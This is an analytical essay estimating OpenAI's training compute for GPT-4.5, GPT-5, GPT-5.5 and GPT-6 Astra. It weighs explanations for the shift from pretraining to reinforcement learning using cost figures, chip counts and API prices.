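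tmychow expects long reasoning to favour large models eventually, because a smarter model needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. At list prices, a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have had to manage with a fifteenth of GPT-5's output tokens to cost the same. That may not be out of the question. By the exchange rate Ord used, in which a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth a thousandfold increase in test-time compute, GPT-4.5's roughly eightfold lead in pretraining would be worth about a twentyfold saving in test-time compute. If the saving came entirely from shorter answers, the larger model would just about break even. Neither number is firm enough to build a product plan on.

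Epoch AI raises the best objection to the whole explanation. If OpenAI worried about the speed or cost of a large model, it could have trained a small one on the large one's answers. This method, called distillation, is cheap compared with training. A million worked answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total, would cost $1.5 million even at GPT-4.5's list price. A small model can't store all the facts a large one does, and small models trained this way tend to do better on benchmarks than in use, but neither problem would have stopped OpenAI from trying.

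To distil a large reasoning model, however, OpenAI would first have had to train one, which takes expensive trials. The cost of serving customers explains why the model sold as GPT-5 is small, but if OpenAI had no large reasoning model behind it, that has more to do with the cost of RL.

### Trouble with pretraining

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI's large pretraining runs didn't produce base models good enough to justify the cost of RL. *What caused OpenAI’s $19.6 billion pivot* (Nusca, 2025) relays two former employees' account that OpenAI first meant Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, to be GPT-5. OpenAI reportedly struggled to make it much better than GPT-4. Someone who believed that RL works best on the strongest base model could still have decided against using GPT-4.5 if it was only modestly better than GPT-4o and each RL step cost fourteen times as much.

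Reports give different reasons for the disappointment, and the most common is a lack of good text. Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, reported that public sources had too little high-quality data for the project, and that OpenAI was having human experts and AI systems create more. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reported that both Google and OpenAI were disappointed with the results of pretraining on artificial data. The OpenAI team also said that data had become the limit. However, OpenAI seems to have found a great many tokens for gpt-oss in 2025, though nobody outside the company knows how many were new, repeated or artificial.

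Falling returns to pretraining are a separate question, and the evidence for them is weaker than the headlines suggested. TechRadar's *OpenAI's next-gen Orion model is hitting a serious bottleneck* repeated a claim by OpenAI employees that Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But OpenAI increased compute about a hundredfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and only about tenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so a smaller gain was to be expected. tmychow's comparison with Llama 3 puts GPT-4.5 on the trend or a little above it.

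Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was "waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". Pretraining already had such returns, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about the same improvement. McGrew expected it to look attractive again once RL's early gains, which took little compute, ran out and RL's returns became log-linear too. His argument compares the returns from the two methods and doesn't imply that pretraining had failed.

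The reports of engineering trouble are more damaging. Victor and Holmes's *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback* described a project that OpenAI began in late 2022 and later abandoned. A training run for it in mid-2023 was so slow that a larger one looked likely to take too long and cost too much. Seetharaman reported that several runs for Orion cost about half a billion dollars each, and that the improvements were too small to justify the cost of operating the model.

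The Decoder, an AI news site, relays a report that changes to pretraining worked on smaller models but not on larger ones. It also reports similar failures in the development of GPT-5, where optimisations stopped working as the model grew. This would be a direct reason to use a smaller model. Developers normally test ideas on small models first, and if those tests don't predict what happens at full size, they can't be confident that a large training run will work.

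Much of this comes from The Information. Both Decoder articles, TechRadar and Palazzolo rely on its reporting, so they don't confirm one another. Seetharaman, who wrote for The Wall Street Journal, and Fortune had their own sources. They agree with The Information more about the disappointment than about its technical cause.

### The claim about GPT-4o

The most quoted statement on the subject comes from *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article about Google's chips published in November 2025. *TPUv7* states that since GPT-4o, released in May 2024, OpenAI's leading researchers had not finished a "successful full-scale pre-training run" that the company then "broadly deployed" as a new frontier model. The article makes this claim to contrast OpenAI with Google and gives no source for it.

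OpenAI did complete a full-scale run after GPT-4o, which produced GPT-4.5. The sentence by Patel and colleagues can still be true because of its qualifiers, since OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 as a research preview, withdrew it within months and said that it was not a frontier model. The sentence would also be consistent with a new but modest base model for GPT-5, provided that they wouldn't call a run of 3e25 FLOP "full-scale".

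Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Runs Back to Scaling Laws* drops the qualifiers. It credits SemiAnalysis with saying that OpenAI had completed no full-scale pretraining run for any next-generation model since GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5. It also credits the firm with claiming that GPT-5 is essentially a heavily fine-tuned GPT-4o. The sentence about pretraining runs doesn't imply that, and the evidence on GPT-5's base model is divided.

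OpenAI's leaders have confirmed part of this account. Mark Chen, by then chief research officer, said on a podcast in late 2025 that the company had put two years into reasoning and in the process "lost a little bit of muscle" in other areas, including pretraining and post-training, according to Analytics India Magazine. He said OpenAI was rebuilding that strength, saw "a lot of room" in large-scale pretraining and had begun training much stronger models. In a memo to staff after Google released Gemini 3, Altman praised Google's recent work, especially in pretraining. The Decoder's report on the memo also mentions a model codenamed Shallotpeat, which a person familiar with the matter said OpenAI was developing to fix bugs in its pretraining.

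Chen and The Information's sources disagree about which came first, the turn to reasoning or the trouble with pretraining. Chen says OpenAI chose reasoning and its pretraining weakened from neglect. The Decoder relays that OpenAI struggled with pretraining and turned to reasoning as a result. Chen had a reason to prefer his version, since neglect is less embarrassing than failure and easier to reverse. His version also fits poorly with the GPT-4.5 team's account. Two years before the podcast was late 2023, and in 2024 the GPT-4.5 run took "almost all of OpenAI's effort", one team member said in April 2025. Neglect better describes the months after GPT-4.5 than the run itself.

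Gemini 3 is the strongest evidence that the weakness in pretraining was specific to OpenAI. Google faced much the same shortage of public text but still improved its latest model through better pretraining. The Information calls pretraining an area in which OpenAI "has recently struggled" and notes that many researchers consider it the key to models that can handle subjects outside their training data.

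But Google's different hardware complicates the comparison. Patel and colleagues write that Google has linked its own chips within and across racks since 2017, years before Nvidia's rack-scale systems. They also say that Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rely mostly on chips from Google and Amazon. Companies with large pools of connected memory could benefit from a big base model sooner than OpenAI could. Some of what looks like skill in pretraining may be the ability to use a large model once it has been pretrained.

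On balance, the cost of RL and the memory limits of 2024 hardware better explain why OpenAI didn't use GPT-4.5 for the RL. Problems with pretraining better explain why it had no new base model, larger than GPT-4o's but cheaper to run than GPT-4.5's, to use instead.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what has to change before OpenAI builds a flagship model on a very large pretraining run.

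| Explanation | What has to change | What later models should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | OpenAI has enough chips to run large projects side by side | Larger runs soon after new data centres open, even if competition stays fierce |
| Cost of RL on a large model | Chip time gets cheaper and the recipes settle | A large base with a modest amount of RL at first, then more |
| Too few tasks | Developers build more tasks and graders | RL grows first, and pretraining grows once extra RL costs as much |
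| Memory and serving cost | OpenAI gets enough NVL72 racks | Larger models at higher prices, or small ones distilled from large ones |
| Trouble with pretraining | OpenAI repairs its methods or finds better data | Large runs return only after the repair, however many chips arrive |

The first four obstacles are temporary, so they all imply that large pretraining will return. Epoch AI made this forecast in September 2025, saying that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI acknowledged that a lack of good pretraining data or RL environments might be a harder limit than it expected. Josh You thought a 1e27 pretraining run was unlikely before 2027. tmychow also expected pretraining to return, because of the cost of long reasoning and RL in many domains.

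The order of events is better evidence of which explanation was right than a return to large runs alone, because OpenAI may also have fixed whatever was wrong with its pretraining, as SemiAnalysis said in 2026 that it had. If memory was the main obstacle, OpenAI should have moved to larger models as soon as it had the racks, with no sign of a change in method. If pretraining was the obstacle, it should have kept shipping models on a modest base for a while after it got the racks, until a run with revised methods succeeded.

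OpenAI has made this hard to check. It reportedly finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. But when asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether GPT-6 Astra came from a new pretraining run, Brockman declined to discuss it.

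## What the two models show about OpenAI's whole compute budget

The claim that OpenAI moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL) can refer to the final training runs of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or to all of the company's spending on compute at the time. The estimates for the two models are evidence about the final training runs. Testing the claim about total spending requires evidence from OpenAI's finances, and most of that evidence doesn't separate pretraining from RL.

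### Subtracting one run from the other

Estimates for the two models imply that RL replaced only part of the pretraining compute OpenAI cut between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so the final training run shrank. If GPT-4.5 took 1e26 FLOP, which is on the low side for the hardware estimate, and 1% of that was post-training, its pretraining took 9.9e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5's pretraining is 3e25, about 7e25 less. GPT-5's RL took 10% to 200% as much compute as its pretraining, or 3e24 to 6e25. If all of GPT-4.5's post-training counts as RL, RL compute rose by 2e24 to 5.9e25, which is less than the fall in pretraining across the whole range.

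The table shows the same subtraction for three estimates of GPT-4.5's compute. The last three columns give the rise in RL compute as a percentage of the fall in pretraining compute, each for a different ratio of RL to pretraining in GPT-5.

| GPT-4.5's total compute | Fall in pretraining | Replaced if RL was 10% | Replaced if RL was 45% | Replaced if RL was 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4e25 (from test scores) | 3.3e25 | 7% | 39% | 178% |
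| 1e26 | 6.9e25 | 3% | 18% | 86% |
| 2.3e26 (from chips, middle case) | 2.0e26 | under 1% | 6% | 29% |

With the middle hardware estimate and RL at the midpoint of its range, OpenAI added about one FLOP of RL for every eighteen FLOP of pretraining it removed. The result is much weaker with the score-based estimate in the top row, where RL at its midpoint offset over a third of the pretraining cut. Under that estimate, GPT-5's final run was larger than GPT-4.5's if RL took more than about 113% as much compute as pretraining.

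The pretraining figure for GPT-5 could also be too low. If OpenAI overtrained GPT-5 as heavily as Nesov thinks possible, pretraining took 6e25 to 1.2e26 FLOP. That is still at least 1.1e26 FLOP less than the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. Compared with the score-based estimate, pretraining compute either barely fell or rose, so there was little or none to move to reinforcement learning.

RL replaced more of the lost pretraining compute when measured in chip time than in FLOP. In the Epoch AI newsletter *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For RL, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The geometric means of these ranges imply that a FLOP of RL takes about twice as much chip time as a FLOP of pretraining under the main-text assumption,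 and about seven times as much under the appendix assumption. Nesov's factor of four lies between the two. With that factor, RL replaced about a quarter of the lost chip time at the midpoint and more than all of it at the top of the range.

### What OpenAI spent in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's 2024 spending is known mainly from documents it showed investors that September, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models), and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost across several years' accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, and so estimates that OpenAI bought about $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two to get $5 billion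 of R&D compute, about 74% of the $6.8 billion total.

The figures include a forecast for the last quarter of the year, and they depend heavily on the two-year assumption. With a four-year spread, research compute would be $4 billion, and R&D compute would be $7 billion instead of $5 billion. Epoch AI, using The Information's projections, puts R&D compute at about $9 billion in 2025, which is an 80% rise from $5 billion but only a 29% rise from $7 billion.

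Audited accounts leaked in 2026 give firmer totals for OpenAI's R&D expenses, which rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter confirmed the numbers to the Financial Times. These expenses include researchers' pay as well as computing, so they can't replace the $5 billion and $9 billion.

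The accounts also show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025, which Zitron thinks most likely means the cost of training models. If he is right, spending on R&D compute was well above the projected $9 billion before counting OpenAI's other cloud suppliers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points to a slightly lower number. It reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. This implies about $8 billion of R&D compute that year. R&D made up a larger share, 62%, of the $17.2 billion in payments to Microsoft. Whichever estimate is closer, OpenAI spent more on R&D compute in 2025 than in 2024, even with the four-year spread.

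OpenAI's computing capacity grew faster than its spending. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 210,000 in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. If R&D received 74% of that capacity in 2024 and half in 2025, OpenAI's researchers had nearly three times as much computing in the year it released GPT-5 as in the year it pretrained GPT-4.5.

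The shift that outsiders can see in OpenAI's overall compute budget is towards inference, or serving customers, which rose from about 26% of compute spending in 2024 to 40% or 50% in 2025, depending on the source. Some of that growth follows from RL, because reasoning models write much longer answers, but OpenAI also gained many users. The smaller share left for R&D is compatible with any split of R&D spending between pretraining and RL.

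More recent totals are larger but no more detailed. The Decoder reports internal projections of nearly $440 billion in training costs by the end of the decade, out of $665 billion for training and running models. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) repeats a December report by The Information that the company's spending surged in the second half of the year. Cash burn is spending minus income, so it is a poor guide to R&D spending.

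### The small share that went to final runs

Final training runs used little of this money. Epoch AI estimated that the runs for models OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the year's R&D compute spending. These models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the early version of o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo. GPT-4.5 alone cost $390 million in the middle estimate, or 8% of R&D compute spending.

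GPT-5's final run took an even smaller share of a larger budget. If RL used 45% as much FLOP as pretraining and ran at a quarter of the efficiency, the run took about 66 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $130 million, or about 1.5% of the $9 billion budget. If RL used twice as much FLOP as pretraining, the run cost about $430 million, or almost 5%. At the midpoint of these estimates, OpenAI spent $260 million less on GPT-5's final run than on GPT-4.5's, enough to pay for only about 6% of the roughly $4 billion increase in its yearly R&D compute.

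RL in final training runs took a small share of OpenAI's R&D compute in both 2024 and 2025. In its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that RL for the o-series models (o1, o3 and their smaller versions) took between 1% and 30% as much compute as their base model. At 30%, RL for one full-sized model built on the largest GPT-4o that Epoch AI thought plausible would have taken 1.5e25 FLOP. If RL ran a quarter as efficiently as pretraining, that would have cost about $95 million, or 2% of the 2024 R&D compute budget. GPT-5's RL cost about $86 million at the midpoint estimate, or 1% of the larger 2025 budget.

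The other nine tenths of the 2024 budget could contain a much bigger shift. Denain and Wu list what it probably paid for, including experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. No one has publicly divided this spending between pretraining and RL. If OpenAI had moved just a tenth of it from pretraining experiments to RL experiments, the shift would have been $450 million, more than the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's whole run. Outside estimates of final runs would not have shown it.

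Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) summarises the finding as "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". Epoch AI subtracted its own estimates for the final runs from reported spending and counted the remainder as "experiments", which may include very large pretraining runs that failed.

Final runs' share of compute spending also differs from their share of FLOP. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and chips wait between runs. If final runs achieved 35% of peak speed and everything else achieved 15%, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for about 20% of the FLOP.

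### Cases that are hard to count

If GPT-4.5 produced training data for GPT-5, which of the two used more compute depends on how much of GPT-4.5's compute is counted toward GPT-5. Generating ten billion tokens with a model of 1.4 trillion active parameters takes 2.8e22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-5's estimated total of 5e25. Counting all of GPT-4.5's training compute as well raises GPT-5's total to 2.8e26, above GPT-4.5's 2.3e26. But counted this way, every distilled model uses more compute than its teacher, so the comparison can't show whether OpenAI changed its method.

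Whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model in the budget for the model it helps train is also a question outside OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model had helped to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI's list of large models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Including Claude's training compute in MiniMax's budget would make that budget meaningless, since MiniMax never paid for it. The sensible rule is to count the compute a company used during the budget period and leave the teacher model's training compute in the budget where it was first counted.

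Reused base models cause the opposite problem. Suppose OpenAI pretrained one base with 3e25 FLOP and made three reasoning models from it, using 1%, 10% and 45% of that amount for RL, or 1.7e25 FLOP in total. Adding up the three models' totals counts the base three times, which makes RL look like 16% of the compute. Since the base was pretrained only once, RL's actual share was 36%.

Denain and Wu avoid counting a base model twice when a company releases both the base and a fine-tuned version. Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP likewise leaves out variants of a model already on it. Adding up per-model totals without this adjustment would count a shared base more than once. If GPT-5 shares a base with o3 or GPT-4o, its total includes pretraining already done for the earlier model, so comparing it with GPT-4.5's total understates how far OpenAI's new compute had shifted towards RL.

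Abandoned runs matter most for GPT-4.5. Seetharaman reported a cost of half a billion dollars for each Orion run. At that rate, two abandoned runs would have cost $1 billion, twice Epoch AI's estimate for the final runs of all the models in its 2024 count. They would be counted as "experiments" even though all the money was spent on pretraining. Some of the drop in pretraining from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 might therefore be a drop in failed runs, which neither model's total includes.

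It is just as hard to say when work on a model began. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on R&D in 2025. They found no clean way to assign part of it to GPT-5, because the share depends on whether o1, o3 and failed experiments count. As an illustration, they counted R&D spending over the four months from o3's release in April 2025 to GPT-5's launch and got about $5 billion.

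OpenAI's audited R&D spending in 2024 averaged $2.6 billion per four months, so GPT-5 appears to have cost about twice as much to develop as GPT-4.5 if each is assigned four months of spending. But GPT-4.5's team said the project had started about two years before April 2025. If all R&D spending in 2024 counts towards GPT-4.5, it cost $7.8 billion, more than the $5 billion for GPT-5. Scaling GPT-5's figure up to match the audited total for 2025 gives $6.4 billion, which is still lower. Neither comparison is right, because OpenAI was developing several other products in both periods. Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 took more development compute is plausible mainly because OpenAI had many more chips by then.

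The EU AI Act contains an official rule for counting training compute, although lawmakers wrote it to identify models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk once a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Its recitals count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. GPT-5's total would therefore have to include the compute used to generate its training data with GPT-4.5. The wording doesn't obviously cover the compute used to train GPT-4.5 itself.

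The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a developer's further training of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle. When another company modifies the model, using more than a third of the original training compute is a sign that the company has become responsible for a new model. If that test applied to OpenAI's own models, o1 would still count as a version of GPT-4o with RL at 1% or 20% of GPT-4o's compute, while RL at 45% would make GPT-5 a new model even if it used an old base. The 1e25 threshold doesn't distinguish GPT-4.5 from GPT-5, because both exceed it on every estimate discussed here.

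### Whether other developers did the same

The small share of compute that OpenAI used for final training runs seems to be normal. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' published models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
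|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that follows others can skip some failed ideas, so it might use a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12%, which Denain and Wu call a lower bound because they couldn't also remove video research from the total. The estimates for these three companies have wide error bars. They are enough to show that final runs usually take a minority of R&D compute, but they don't support much beyond that.

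In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and was working to raise that to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of GPT-5's RL has a midpoint of $86 million and a top of $380 million, which would put it at or below the bottom of that scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling RL at the same rate for at most one or two years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure.

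According to Epoch AI, most leading models from OpenAI and its rivals used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute of the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Grok-3, which came 23 months after GPT-4, almost exactly matched that growth rate, with about 22 times GPT-4's compute. But the largest models weren't reliably the best. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which didn't clearly beat competitors on benchmarks.

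GPT-5's estimated 5e25 FLOP matches Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic also sold a larger reasoning model, Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.5e26 FLOP. xAI seems to have added RL without giving up a big pretraining run, if its chart showing equal compute for RL and pretraining in Grok 4 is accurate. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew its large model, GPT-4.5, and did not replace it with a large reasoning model. The comparison with Anthropic is shaky, however, because Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 relies partly on that model's likely similarity to GPT-4.5.

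Anthropic's budget moved in a different direction from OpenAI's. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Compute can be examined separately using Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that training, research and internal use took at least $1.2 billion (51%) of the $2.33 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and at least $5.93 billion (66%) of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

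OpenAI's R&D share fell between 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The two comparisons cover different periods, and Anthropic says it had too little compute to meet demand, which would have held down its serving share. Anthropic's R&D category includes pretraining, RL, experiments and Claude's work inside the company, such as writing code.

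## Whether large pretraining runs came back with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6

In September 2025, seven weeks after GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI would return to larger training runs. Epoch's best guess was that the next flagship, which it called GPT-6, would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. It has not published a FLOP figure for either, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, prices and chip counts.

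### What Epoch AI forecast

Part of the reasoning was that once RL was no longer a small part of the training run, it could not keep growing much faster than the whole. The other part was that OpenAI's stock of chips was growing faster than its training runs, so a much larger run would tie up less of its capacity than before. Epoch AI pointed to the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which was opening in phases, and to Altman's promise of well over a million GPUs by the end of 2025. It discounted that promise because the count probably included older chips. Its later estimate for the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, suggests that the capacity arrived.

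Epoch AI was unsure whether there would be enough good text and RL environments, and how to define "training compute" when one model produces data for another. Even if growth returned to its old rate, Epoch AI thought it might not stay there for long.

According to a footnote, the extra compute could come from pretraining or RL, so a GPT-6 with three times GPT-4.5's compute would confirm the forecast even if its pretraining run were smaller than GPT-4.5's. It is harder to tell from outside whether large pretraining runs came back than whether total compute rose.

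### GPT-5.5 and its new base model

The evidence that GPT-5.5 had a new base model comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked him about a forthcoming model codenamed Spud. Brockman said he thought of it "as a new base, as a new pretrain" and that about two years of research had gone into it. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* identifies Spud as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. If Brockman meant "new" strictly, GPT-5.5 is not GPT-4.5 with reasoning training added.

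The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* makes a stronger claim in its headline, and AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet* (2026) repeats it without the word "fully". Neither article attributes the claim to anyone. Brockman's remark supports "retrained" but not "first since GPT-4.5". The claim can only be about flagship models, because OpenAI released gpt-oss, which had its own pretraining, in August 2025.

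If the claim is true, OpenAI pretrained GPT-5's base model before GPT-4.5 or alongside it, which would settle the open question about that base model. But an unsourced headline is too weak as evidence for this, especially since Brockman said something in the same interview that suggests otherwise.

### The models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

Kantrowitz asked Brockman why coding models had suddenly become much more dependable in December 2025. Brockman answered that "a lot of it is about the better base models". He said OpenAI had been improving its pretraining for some time, and that December gave "a little taste" of what would come in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that month, so he was probably describing its base model.

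This would make GPT-5.5 at least the second base model since GPT-5, unless "fully retrained" excludes what OpenAI did for GPT-5.2. It might, since Brockman could also have called an older base "better" if OpenAI had updated it as it did for GPT-4.1. He also named several causes for the leap and said no single change explained it.

*GPT5.5 released*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, also assumes that the base model grew between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, though by less than between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This is an informed guess by outsiders. Prices are loosely consistent with it, since GPT-5.4 cost twice as much per input token as GPT-5. Most likely, GPT-5.1 shared GPT-5's base, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 shared a newer one, but OpenAI has confirmed none of this.

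Some of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 almost certainly share a pretrained base model, because they were released so close together. GPT-5.5 came less than nine months after GPT-5, with four numbered models in between, and only six weeks after GPT-5.4 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). A large pretraining run alone takes about three months. Most of these models must have come from further post-training of a base model that OpenAI already had, so a new version number is poor evidence of a new pretraining run.

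### One month from pretraining to release

The Information reported on 24 March 2026 that Spud had only just finished pretraining. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 thirty days later. A contributor to the LessWrong thread found this timeline hard to believe because it left only a month for all the post-training and safety testing. They thought it more likely that pretraining had ended some time before the report and that OpenAI had also rushed the evaluation somewhat.

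Outside testing seems to have left OpenAI less than the full month to prepare the model. Axios reported that some Nvidia employees had tried it for several weeks before the release, and Goldman reported that the Bank of New York had been testing it "in recent weeks". The Next Web reported that OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early partners. If the first testers had the model three weeks before release, OpenAI had about nine days after 24 March to turn a base model into one a bank could use. In the earlier example of RL on a small model, 5,000 updates took at least twelve days, and a larger model would have needed longer.

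The interval may have been short because testers received an early version while RL continued, or because OpenAI saved time by training the new model on answers from GPT-5.4. The simplest explanation, though, is that pretraining had finished weeks or months before the news came out. In that case, the short interval isn't evidence against GPT-5.5 having a new base, but the amount of RL the model received is still unclear.

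One detail in the thread is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 had not received much RL. On OpenAI's four tests of whether a model can help with AI research, it was about level with GPT-5.4 on two, worse on one and better on one. A new base model with less RL than its predecessor could produce results like that, but so could many other things, and four tests are few. Brockman treated the model as unfinished, calling it "a beginning point" in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 "Spud," AI Model Moats* (Kantrowitz, 2026).

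### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has been vaguer about Astra's origins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests that pretraining mattered but doesn't establish that Astra has its own base model. Brockman declined to say whether it does, but he told Stratechery that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever and said it took place at the Stargate site in Texas.

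According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI used about 100,000 or more of the company's Grace Blackwell NVL72 systems. Huang must have been counting GPUs, as Brockman was, rather than server racks, as PC Gamer assumed. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold over seven million, several times as many as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

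A Blackwell GPU performs about 2.5e15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, 2.5 times as many as an H100. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 7.6e24 FLOP a day. Pretraining at that rate would match the middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.3e26 FLOP, in 30 days. RL at a quarter of that utilisation would take about 120 days. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, but a run of a few months on this scale would very probably have used more compute than GPT-4.5's did.

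The pretraining could still have been smaller than GPT-4.5's. For example, 20 days of pretraining and 100 days of RL on the same GPUs would use 1.5e26 and 1.9e26 FLOP, respectively. The total, 3.4e26, is about one and a half times GPT-4.5's, but the pretraining is a third smaller. "Largest-ever training run" would be accurate for such a model. It would also be accurate if OpenAI meant only the number of GPUs, which is how Brockman described the run.

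Epoch AI's worry about definitions applies here too. Axios reports that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. Brockman said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. An outsider can't tell whether the 100,000 GPUs included those running the supervising models.

As of early October 2026, no detailed public estimate of the FLOP used to train GPT-5.5 or Astra seems to exist, so Epoch AI's forecast can't yet be checked. The forecast is much more likely to be right than wrong, since on the most natural reading of OpenAI's description, Astra is larger than GPT-4.5. The next run may be easier to judge. Huang wrote of plans for 400,000 GPUs, which could complete 1e27 FLOP of pretraining in about five weeks. GPT-5 would have needed that much to fit the old naming pattern.

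### What the prices suggest

OpenAI's prices have risen with each of these models, which would make sense if the models were getting larger. The table gives standard API prices per million tokens.

| Model | Release | Input | Output | Input price relative to GPT-5 | Output price relative to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 | 60 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 | 1 | 1 |
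| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 | 2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 | 8 | 5 |

If price were exactly proportional to size and GPT-5 had 100 billion active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have 300 to 400 billion and Astra 500 to 800 billion. With 50 to 100 trillion tokens of text, pretraining would take between 9e25 and 2.4e26 FLOP for GPT-5.5 and between 1.5e26 and 4.8e26 for Astra. Both ranges include the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, but they are too wide to show whether OpenAI returned to pretraining at GPT-4.5's scale with either model.

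Price is not proportional to size, however. OpenAI charges double for a fast mode of Astra that runs the same model up to twice as quickly. By the break-even calculation used earlier for GPT-5, $10 per million input tokens would cover the cost of running a model with more than ten trillion active parameters on H100s, so the price does little to limit how large Astra could be.

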